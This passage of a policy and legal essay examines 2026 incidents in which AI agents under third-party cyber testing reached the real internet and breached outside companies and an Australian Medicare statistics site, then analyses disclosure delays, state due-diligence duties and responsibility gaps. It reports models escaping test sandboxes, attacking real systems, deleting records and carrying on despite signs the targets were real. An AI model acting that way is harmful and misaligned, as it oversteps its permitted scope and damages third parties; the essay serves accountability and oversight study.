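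Anthropic later disclosed that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records, which the company hadn't mentioned in its July account. By then, Anthropic had found a fourth breach, from January, in transcripts that its first search missed. After that, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic began its first search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. It stopped all its cyber tests that day and found the first three breaches the next. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the three companies. It reached two of them before it went public, and neither had noticed a breach. Three days is fairly quick for tracing and contacting strangers, but at least one of the breaches had happened in April. If OpenAI had warned other developers on 5 July, Anthropic might have found the breaches about two weeks earlier.

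Both companies could have prevented the breaches. Irregular was probably the cheapest cost avoider for the open internet connection, since one fix would have protected every client using the same environment. But Anthropic was better placed to put limits in its prompt and monitor its own model. Like the chief information officer at TSB, it also had to make sure its supplier did the job properly.

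Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which committed it to act without conceding that it was solely at fault. It initially described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it attacked was part of the simulation. Irregular would share responsibility for an operational failure but not for a failure of the model, which only Anthropic trained.

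Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that defence. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic now attributes the breaches partly to recklessness and biased reasoning in its models. It still thinks they wouldn't have happened if the test had been offline, so the model's behaviour and the open connection both seem to have been causes.

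Meta was quicker to blame the contractor. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson attributing a breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) relays a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the victim's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Meta can fairly say that Irregular made the mistake, but Meta chose Irregular and supplied the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had promised a full retrospective.

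OpenAI also reported a breach in an Irregular test. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledged that it had unintentionally made internet access available. The company defended controlled internet access as sometimes necessary for a realistic test, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. That is a reason to allow access deliberately and with precautions, but Irregular had left it open by accident.

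Irregular also argued that the cases its clients had disclosed were not "materially separate incidents", because they came from a single test scenario. That may be right for an engineer looking for the cause, but each company that a model attacked needed its own warning and repairs. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were in total, who was responsible for the fixes, or whether anyone had contacted the victims.

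The UK AI Security Institute gave a fuller account when models misbehaved in its own tests. It published the number of incidents and when it detected them, named the models, and told the people and platforms affected. The institute had deliberately given those models internet access, which shows that government testers can create the kind of risk they are trying to measure.

### What the companies changed

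OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

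Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It has since resumed the tests and most of the training. Before resuming the outside tests, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- Keep tests off the internet by default and verify this before each one.
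- Check that the model can actually complete the task.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model during the test and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

These terms replace a vague expectation of care with definite tasks, but Anthropic still has a duty to check that testers perform them. Anthropic admits that third-party tests were the main gap in its earlier security work. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Semafor.

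OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR, on different terms. The investigators at OpenAI spent six days on site and focused on one week in July. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the scope and terms of their work, but the investigators said they had disclosed any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

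Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. This is the conflict between independence and inside knowledge that Thompson described. METR also can't penalise a developer, so its investigations fall short of full accountability in Bovens's sense.

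### Who decided, who had to check and who pays

The investigators at OpenAI didn't examine the warning signs from OpenAI's training runs, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. What the public knows about who ignored the warnings in May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which hasn't named the people who decided to continue. The New York Times reported that executives wanted faster testing, which suggests that people well above the on-call staff may be at fault. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its practices affected its response.

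It is also unclear what Anthropic and Irregular had agreed. Anthropic refers to a "misunderstanding" about internet access, but hasn't explained which company had to confirm that the connection was closed. Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, complained in September that Anthropic hadn't answered his question about whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the tests. He also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If nobody was, both companies neglected to assign a basic task, but a company that had agreed to review them bears more of the blame.

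It is also unclear when Irregular warned its other clients. It knew about the open connection by 27 July, and Meta confirmed its breach on 5 August. According to Shepparton News, Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", so Irregular had information that Meta needed. Irregular may have owed confidentiality to the rival developers it worked for, but it could have told them about a flaw in its own test without revealing whose model had exposed it.

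The companies have described how they secured their systems but have not said who will compensate the victims. In August, The Record reported that it was unclear whether police or regulators had opened investigations, or whether any of the victims in Irregular's tests were considering legal action. Some of those victims had never noticed the intrusion, so they could hardly make a claim until a developer or Irregular told them about it.

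## Which state is responsible when developers work across borders

In June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia had no authority over how OpenAI trained and tested its models. The American government was in a better position to control OpenAI, but it had no particular reason to protect Australian websites.

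### Three grounds for a state's duty

A state might have a duty to prevent harm from AI because the developer is based there, the computing happens there, or the harm occurs there. These can be three different states, as when an American developer runs an agent in a Norwegian data centre and the agent breaks into an Australian hospital's records.

| Ground | State in the example | What it can do | Main weakness |
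|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is based there | United States | Inspect the developer, change how it trains and tests models, and punish it | May put its own company ahead of foreigners |
| The computing happens there | Norway | Shut down the servers or make the data centre check its customers | May not know what customers are running, and they can move the work elsewhere |
| The harm falls there | Australia | Protect its own systems, let victims sue and keep the developer out of its market | Has little power over a company that does no business there |

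The United States should do the most to prevent the harm, because only it can easily change how the developer works. Australia has the strongest reason to act, but much of what it can do comes after the break-in. Norway's duty is mainly to stop the agent once somebody reports it.

Responsibility shifts if the developer publishes the model's weights. Once a Norwegian company downloads them and runs the model itself, the United States can't switch it off, but Norway can. The developer's home state therefore has to act before publication, and the states where people run the model have to deal with what happens afterwards.

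A state that supplies the chips can also control computing abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The limits were meant to hold back a rival, but similar rules could require foreign data centres to meet safety conditions.

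### Attribution and due diligence

International law doesn't normally treat a company's acts as its government's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its articles on the *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of ministries, police and armies are attributable to the state, but a private company's acts generally are only if the company exercises governmental powers, acts under the state's instructions, direction or control, or does something the state later adopts as its own.

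If the National Security Agency had told OpenAI to break into the Medicare website, the United States would be responsible for the break-in. Nothing public suggests that it did. Funding a developer or buying its models wouldn't be enough to make the United States responsible. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but didn't attribute their abuses to the United States because the country lacked effective control over the operations in question.

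Even when private conduct can't be attributed to a state, the state can be responsible for its own failure to take reasonable steps. McGill University's *With Due Diligence* notes that due diligence has traditionally applied in such cases.

The ICJ's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), established an early version of this duty. Mines in Albanian waters had struck two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The Court never determined who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. It said a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Britain had no direct proof of what Albania knew, so the Court inferred it from the circumstances. A country attacked by a foreign AI agent would have a similar problem, because the evidence would be in the developer's logs.

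*Pulp Mills* (2010) added a duty to supervise. A Finnish company had built a pulp mill in Uruguay, on a river that forms the border with Argentina. Argentina sued Uruguay because the mill was there, even though its owner was based in Finland. The Court held that Uruguay had to adopt suitable environmental rules, enforce them and supervise private operators. It also held that a state must assess the impact of a planned industrial activity that may cause significant harm across a border.

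Argentina won only part of its case. Uruguay had broken a treaty between the two countries by failing to notify and consult properly before authorising the mill, but Argentina hadn't shown that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution. A state can therefore breach a duty to give notice even when nobody proves any damage.

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) applied due diligence to a harm that comes from almost every country. States must meet a stringent standard of care in preventing significant harm to the climate system, even if they are not parties to the climate treaties. Mondaq's *The ICJ and the Climate Crisis* explains that they must therefore regulate and monitor private companies, enforce the rules, and notify and consult other states. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) stresses that this is still a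 duty of conduct, so harm alone doesn't put a state in breach.

The Court also accepted that many states contribute to climate change, but thought each could still be responsible for its own failures. When the emissions come from a private company, the state's failure might be that it didn't regulate the company. The advisory opinion isn't binding, but courts and governments give such opinions considerable weight.

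### Whether the reasoning extends to AI

No international court has decided whether a state must prevent its AI developers from harming people abroad. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have this duty because they must protect the right to life against any threat, including one from AI. It relies partly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory if the activity that caused it began inside their territory.

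This argument is weakest against the United States, the country with the most frontier developers, because it has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Inter-American Court interprets. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights also refused to let six young Portuguese people bring climate claims against countries other than Portugal, because the claimants weren't within those countries' jurisdiction.

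The general duty not to harm other states is more promising, but lawyers apply it less strictly to hacking than to pollution. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* reports that an international group of experts on cyber operations recognised a narrower duty than the one in environmental law. It applies only when a state knows about an operation and the harm is serious, and it doesn't require the state to prevent operations in advance or monitor for them. Even this may be more than some governments accept, since the United States, Britain and Israel have all doubted that this duty of due diligence is binding in cyberspace.

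Whether the stricter duty applies to an escaped AI agent therefore depends partly on whether the escape is more like a factory accident or a cyberattack. The factory accident seems the better comparison when a frontier developer's agent escapes. Monitoring for cyberattacks could require a state to watch millions of people's internet traffic, but only a few companies train frontier models, and their home states know who they are and could inspect them before a test begins. This reasoning wouldn't justify a duty to monitor everyone who uses an AI agent.

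A claim against the United States over the Medicare breach would fail either test. There is no sign that the American government knew about the breach in June, and the Australian government itself called the consequences minor. A blackout caused by an escaped agent would support a much stronger claim, especially now that governments know from the incidents of 2026 that such escapes are possible.

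Australia would also struggle to get the case heard. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and China doesn't give general consent, so consent would have to come from a treaty or a special agreement. A due diligence duty may influence what these governments say and do, but a country harmed by their developers can rarely enforce it in court.

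### How duties reach multinational companies

A state can also impose duties on foreign developers directly, as a condition of doing business in its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI model or system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU.

Before selling a general-purpose model in the EU, a provider based elsewhere must appoint an authorised representative there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it thinks the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. (Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.)

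The representative gives the AI Office someone to contact inside the EU, but fines for breaching the model rules fall on the provider. If the provider has no assets in the EU and refuses to pay, the EU's main remaining option is to keep the provider's products out. Exclusion is a serious threat to a company with millions of European customers, but not to a laboratory with none.

The Act also largely excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. The agent that broke into the Medicare website used an unreleased model. If it had broken into a French website, the Act might not have applied, even though OpenAI sells other models in France.

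Courts can sometimes hold a parent company responsible for what its foreign subsidiary does. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued a British mining group over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The UK Supreme Court held that owning a subsidiary doesn't by itself create a duty to the people it harms. But a parent may owe them a duty if it takes over, supervises or advises on the harmful activity, or if it publicly claims to supervise the subsidiary but doesn't. In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the same court let Nigerian communities pursue claims against Shell's parent company over oil spills, and accepted that group-wide policies could create a duty. In both cases the court decided only that the claim was arguable.

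These cases matter most for laboratories that belong to larger groups. Google DeepMind, for example, is a British company whose American parent is Alphabet. If Alphabet overruled DeepMind's safety staff and ordered a release, *Vedanta* would support a claim that Alphabet owed a duty to the people harmed. A parent could try to avoid this duty by leaving safety to the subsidiary, but it would have trouble avoiding it after publishing a safety framework for the whole group. The cases add less for OpenAI, because victims would already want to sue the company that trains the models.

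International standards are more demanding of companies but harder to enforce. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses and help remedy any it causes. It should also try to prevent abuses linked to its products through its business relationships. These responsibilities apply whether or not local law requires them, so a developer can't justify hiding a danger to people's rights by pointing out that no law required disclosure. The principles only encourage home states to set expectations for their companies' conduct abroad, and don't treat regulating that conduct as a general requirement of human rights law.

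The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises set out similar expectations as steps. A company should look for possible harms in its own operations and its supply chain, prevent or reduce them, check whether its measures work, report on them and help provide a remedy. Governments that adhere to the guidelines must run a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints. Australia and the United States have one, but China doesn't adhere to the guidelines. A contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it can't make a company take part or pay compensation.

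### The Medicare breach

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics site. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Most of the dates below come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by the Australian Computer Society.

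| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the site (18 June in San Francisco) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the site offline |
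| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |
| 23 November | A minister releases the emails and messages |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after its security team recorded the breach to tell Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that it should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information. The delay mattered because the agency's website still had the flaw. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

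OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The government then took another week to tell the people responsible for national cybersecurity and AI safety. One official also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. That might have given the agency time to fix the flaw, but it could also have left other organisations with similar flaws without a warning. Regardless of OpenAI's duties to Australia, the Australian government owed its citizens a secure website and a quick response.

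The government had few ways to compel OpenAI to act. Services Australia could take its own site offline but couldn't order OpenAI to hand over its logs. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that they could currently choose whether to report such breaches. The inquiry also had no realistic way to make OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, travel from the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he declined to appear and sent Kwon instead.

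Australian police could have investigated, but they said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action. Proving a hacking offence would have been hard if nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. Police would also have needed American help to get evidence held in the United States. The American government could have questioned OpenAI much more easily, but no federal law specifically required the company to report the breach to either country's government.

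The government's review recommended changes to both reporting and criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that one proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted the model to break in. Britain already uses such offences for bribery and fraud, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that Britain's growing enforcement against foreign conduct will extend to AI agents. A conviction could lead to a fine against a developer's Australian business, but bringing an American executive to trial would be harder because extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

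The planned regulator would be able to penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent tests, but the law isn't due in Parliament until 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the review recommended mandatory reporting, although the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) asks the government only to "consider" it. The review also suggests protecting developers that disclose incidents, which could encourage them to report near misses.

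Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes the new duties as applying to frontier developers operating in Australia. If the law defines "operating in Australia" by sales or offices, it will not cover a foreign laboratory whose agent reaches Australia only over the internet. The duty to report a breach should also apply whenever the victim is in Australia, though it would still be difficult to enforce.

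Australia is also trying to gain influence by hosting the computing. The government wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it thinks this would give it more access to them. That could work if the right to build a data centre came with inspections and reporting duties. But a country competing for data centres may be tempted to require less of companies than its rivals do.

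### The US–China incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

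The governments can pass on only the warnings they receive. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each country first needs a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree which incidents are serious enough to share. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese health website in June, the channel might not have carried a warning until OpenAI chose to tell someone.

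China's rules have a similar gap. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to meet content and security requirements, and services that can shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules don't cover companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An unreleased Chinese model that escaped during a test would therefore fall outside them, much as an unreleased American model may fall outside the EU's AI Act. Other Chinese laws require companies to report cybersecurity incidents, but they deal mainly with incidents on a company's own networks. Chinese officials can also pressure a company without a specific AI law, but a foreign government can't rely on them to do so.

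By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each also has a reason to stay silent about an accident, because admitting it may reveal what its models can do. The channel looks most useful for an accident that the other side could mistake for an attack, such as an agent that shuts down a hospital, because silence could then be more dangerous than disclosure.

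Bessent said the two presidents later agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without agreed wording, neither government can easily show that the other has broken its promise.

### The case for and against a treaty body

A treaty could make states responsible for private AI developers, just as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes them responsible for what their private companies do in space. A 1972 convention makes the state that launches an object pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3m.

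A similar rule for AI would let Australia claim compensation from the United States, which could then recover the money from OpenAI. It would also give the United States a financial reason to inspect OpenAI's tests. Governments can usually tell who launched a satellite, but it may be much harder to tell which model carried out a cyberattack, or whether the model's home state should pay if a stranger downloaded the weights and retrained it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, outlines a global scheme for compensation and accountability, but notes that it would require rival powers to cooperate.

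The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and needed in large numbers for frontier training.

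Scher and colleagues want an agreement that covers everyone, which is a good answer to the objection that one country's restraint achieves little. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and that inspections could expose secrets. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

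An executive council of the United States and China would govern the agreement, though other states could join it later. This might make decisions faster, but countries like Australia would initially be exposed to the risks without having a vote. A limit based on computing power would also need frequent revision as developers learn to train more capable models with less of it. President Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so the United States is unlikely to join such a body while he is in office.

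A body that only received incident reports and warned the affected countries would be easier to accept, because it wouldn't have to inspect chips or limit training, and developers could report a breach without revealing how their models work. Member states would need to require those reports by law, including for unreleased models. With such a body, Australia could have fixed its website weeks earlier than it did, although the warning couldn't have come before OpenAI found the breach in August.

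## Whether dividing a duty makes it less likely to be met

In the invoice case, the evaluator and the developer both knew about the flaw, and neither warned the bank. Cases like this raise two worries about dividing a duty. Each party may leave the job to the others, so that nobody does it, and when harm follows, there may be no single party to blame. These worries need separate answers, because a rule for assigning blame won't necessarily ensure that the bank is warned in time.

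### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma*, by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985), models the first worry as a game. Suppose N companies have noticed the same dangerous flaw. A single public warning would protect them all and be worth b to each. The company that gives it would use staff time and annoy suppliers, a loss of c, which is less than b. The companies decide at the same time, without talking to one another.

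Let q be the chance that any one company stays silent. A company that gives the warning gets b − c for certain. A company that stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 are silent too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(N−1)). If one choice were worth more, every company would make it, and then each would do better to switch. If all of them behave alike, the game can therefore settle only where the two choices are worth the same:

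b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q^(N−1) = c/b

Each company then stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that all N do is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the warning costs a fifth of what it is worth to each company, the results are:

| Companies that know | Chance that each one warns | Chance that nobody warns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
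| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding companies makes a warning less likely, because each company relies on the others a little more than it should. If five companies were each as willing to speak as a company in a pair, the chance of silence would be only 0.03%. The effect levels off, however, and going from five companies to a hundred adds only about six percentage points to the chance of silence. Diekmann also notes that each company can expect to gain only b − c, exactly what it would have got by giving the warning itself.

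The game has other stable solutions, in which one particular company always gives the warning and the rest never do. The chosen company prefers b − c to nothing, and the others have no reason to give the warning themselves. The companies only have to agree beforehand which one will give it.

Penalties also help, but how much depends on how the law divides them. Suppose a warning is worth $10m to each of five companies and costs $2m to give. If a court fines every company $10m when nobody warns, the chance of silence falls from 13% to 6%. If the five split a single $10m fine, it falls only to 11%. Fining any company that knew and said nothing, even if another spoke up, works better still, because all five will warn once that fine exceeds $2m. This supports overlapping legal duties, provided each party owes the whole duty and not a fraction of it.

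Real people are less calculating than Diekmann's players. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to everyone in a small group except one member. The others could volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help that person, and only the first volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered as soon as they could, which suggests that they wanted to be the one who helped. Public recognition raised this share from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4.

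A larger group is more likely to include someone this eager to help. If 15% of companies were as eager, there would be a 4% chance of finding none among 20 companies, but a 44% chance among five, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Sole responsibility doesn't guarantee action either. In the same experiment, about 40% of subjects refused to help when they were the only person who could and helping cost $4. In a model where players somewhat dislike not knowing how likely the others are to act, Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, finds that larger groups become certain to produce a volunteer.

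For companies, the game is a good model of giving notice, where one message can be enough, but a poor model of slowing AI development, which needs nearly everyone to take part. It also assumes that each party is better off acting than if no one acts. A developer that hides a flaw to protect a product launch may lose more than it gains by disclosing the flaw, and would then stay silent even if no other company knew.

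### Bystanders and spare safeguards

The best-known evidence is an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

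These percentages are each person's chance of helping, and the victim needs only one helper. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that nobody helps is 0.69⁵, or 16%. For two people at 62% it is 14%, and for one person at 85% it is 15%. So the victim was about equally likely to get help in each case. The experiment shows that each person is less likely to act when a duty is shared, but it doesn't show that the duty is less likely to be met.

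Later work supports that distinction. *The Bystander-Effect* (Peter Fischer and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effects from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and the reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Richard Philpot and colleagues, 2020) examined security footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during 91% of the conflicts, and someone was more likely to step in when more people were present.

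Unlike strangers in an emergency, companies have staff whose job is to respond, and they can telephone one another. But they also have lawyers who may advise them to say nothing. The experiments probably apply best to employees inside a company, such as engineers who all receive the same alert. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam found in 2002 that people replied more often, and more helpfully, to an email sent only to them than to one visibly sent to others as well. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tips, and someone might have seen it sooner if it had been addressed to a particular person.

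The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Each guard may work less hard because others are on duty, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Each added guard is also another person who might help a thief.

Suppose one safety officer misses 5% of serious alerts. Adding a second officer who is just as careful, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would cut the chance that both miss an alert to 0.25%. But if each relaxes and misses 25%, both will miss 6.25%, which is worse than having one officer. The second officer does harm only if each officer's miss rate rises above about 22%, more than four times the original rate.

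Mistakes with a shared cause are a more likely problem for AI companies. Several developers, each a separate company with its own staff, relied on Irregular's test environment, and one open internet connection exposed them all. Sagan's argument applies more directly to firms than the bystander experiments do, because it is about organisations. However, it rests on cases and reasoning, so it shows that extra safeguards can backfire but not how often.

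### Whether AI leaves nobody to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the second worry its usual name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it hurts someone as a result, nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that it couldn't always hold anyone responsible for them.

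In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such a gap. He argues that we hold people responsible in several ways, including demanding an explanation and correcting future behaviour, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with AI. A developer that couldn't have predicted a particular failure can still explain its tests and fix the model.

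Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether a responsibility gap, if one exists, would be bad. When everyone took proper care, it may be correct to blame nobody. Victims still need compensation and companies still need a reason to be careful, but the law can provide both without finding anyone at fault, as strict liability does.

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that the people who design a system should take responsibility for what it does even when they aren't to blame, much as parents answer for a child. Goetze calls this connection between designers and what their system does moral entanglement. A designer who shrugs off a death her system caused does seem to have failed in some way. But a large model may have hundreds of designers, and her sense of responsibility doesn't determine which of them has to do what.

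Matthias's argument is strongest if responsibility requires predicting the exact event. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. But its staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, so it could foresee that kind of trouble, and Thompson's view requires no more foresight than that. Unpredictability also doesn't weaken a developer's duty to take precautions, because a developer that can't tell what its agents will do has more reason to keep them contained.

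### Two factories and a river

Some responsibility gaps come from the way a group makes decisions, not from machines that learn. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts a party as responsible for a bad outcome only if it could have guaranteed a better one, whatever the others did. In the paper's example, factories A and B store pollutant beside a river, 15kg is enough to kill the fish, and both factories dump everything they have.

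| Stored by A and B | How they decide | Who could have guaranteed that the fish lived? |
|---|---|---|
| 20kg and 10kg | At the same time | A |
| 10kg and 10kg | At the same time | Both |
| 20kg and 20kg | At the same time | Neither |
| 20kg and 20kg | A first, then B, who knows what A did | Neither |

When each factory has 20kg, neither can save the fish alone, so nobody is responsible on this definition. It helps if the factories decide in turn. If A goes first and holds back, B knows that the fish's lives depend on its choice, and B is responsible if it dumps. If A dumps, nobody is responsible for the dead fish, but A is responsible for that gap in responsibility, because it could have held back and left the outcome to B. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that if n parties each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than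 n.

Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one, and otherwise the chair is. But if the chair falls ill and has no replacement, nobody is responsible at that level either. The same could happen at a laboratory whose head of incident response has no deputy.

The third row of the table resembles the case in which two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day. Thompson's test counts both companies as causes, but Jiang and Naumov's counts neither. Thompson's seems better for assigning blame, since a factory shouldn't escape blame just because its neighbour was equally reckless. Jiang and Naumov's stricter test is more useful for designing procedures, because it identifies who could have prevented the harm on their own.

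Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, apply the same test to yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see the earlier steps. They find that the only procedures that never leave a gap are those in which, however events unfold, one person at some point has the power to settle the matter either way. They call this an "elected dictatorship". For example, suppose a dean who could decide alone hands an unpopular decision to a committee of three. No member can guarantee the result, so none is individually responsible for it, but the dean still is. A chief executive who did the same with the release of a model would also be responsible.

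This argument does not mean that safety requires giving one person all the power. Naumov and Tao's example is the rule for launching American nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the president and two officers turning their keys together. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one happens. The gap appears only if the missiles are not launched, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone. Similarly, if the chief executive and the head of safety must both agree to release a model, each is responsible for a dangerous release. Warnings need the opposite rule, under which any of several people can send one alone, so that all of them are responsible if no one does.

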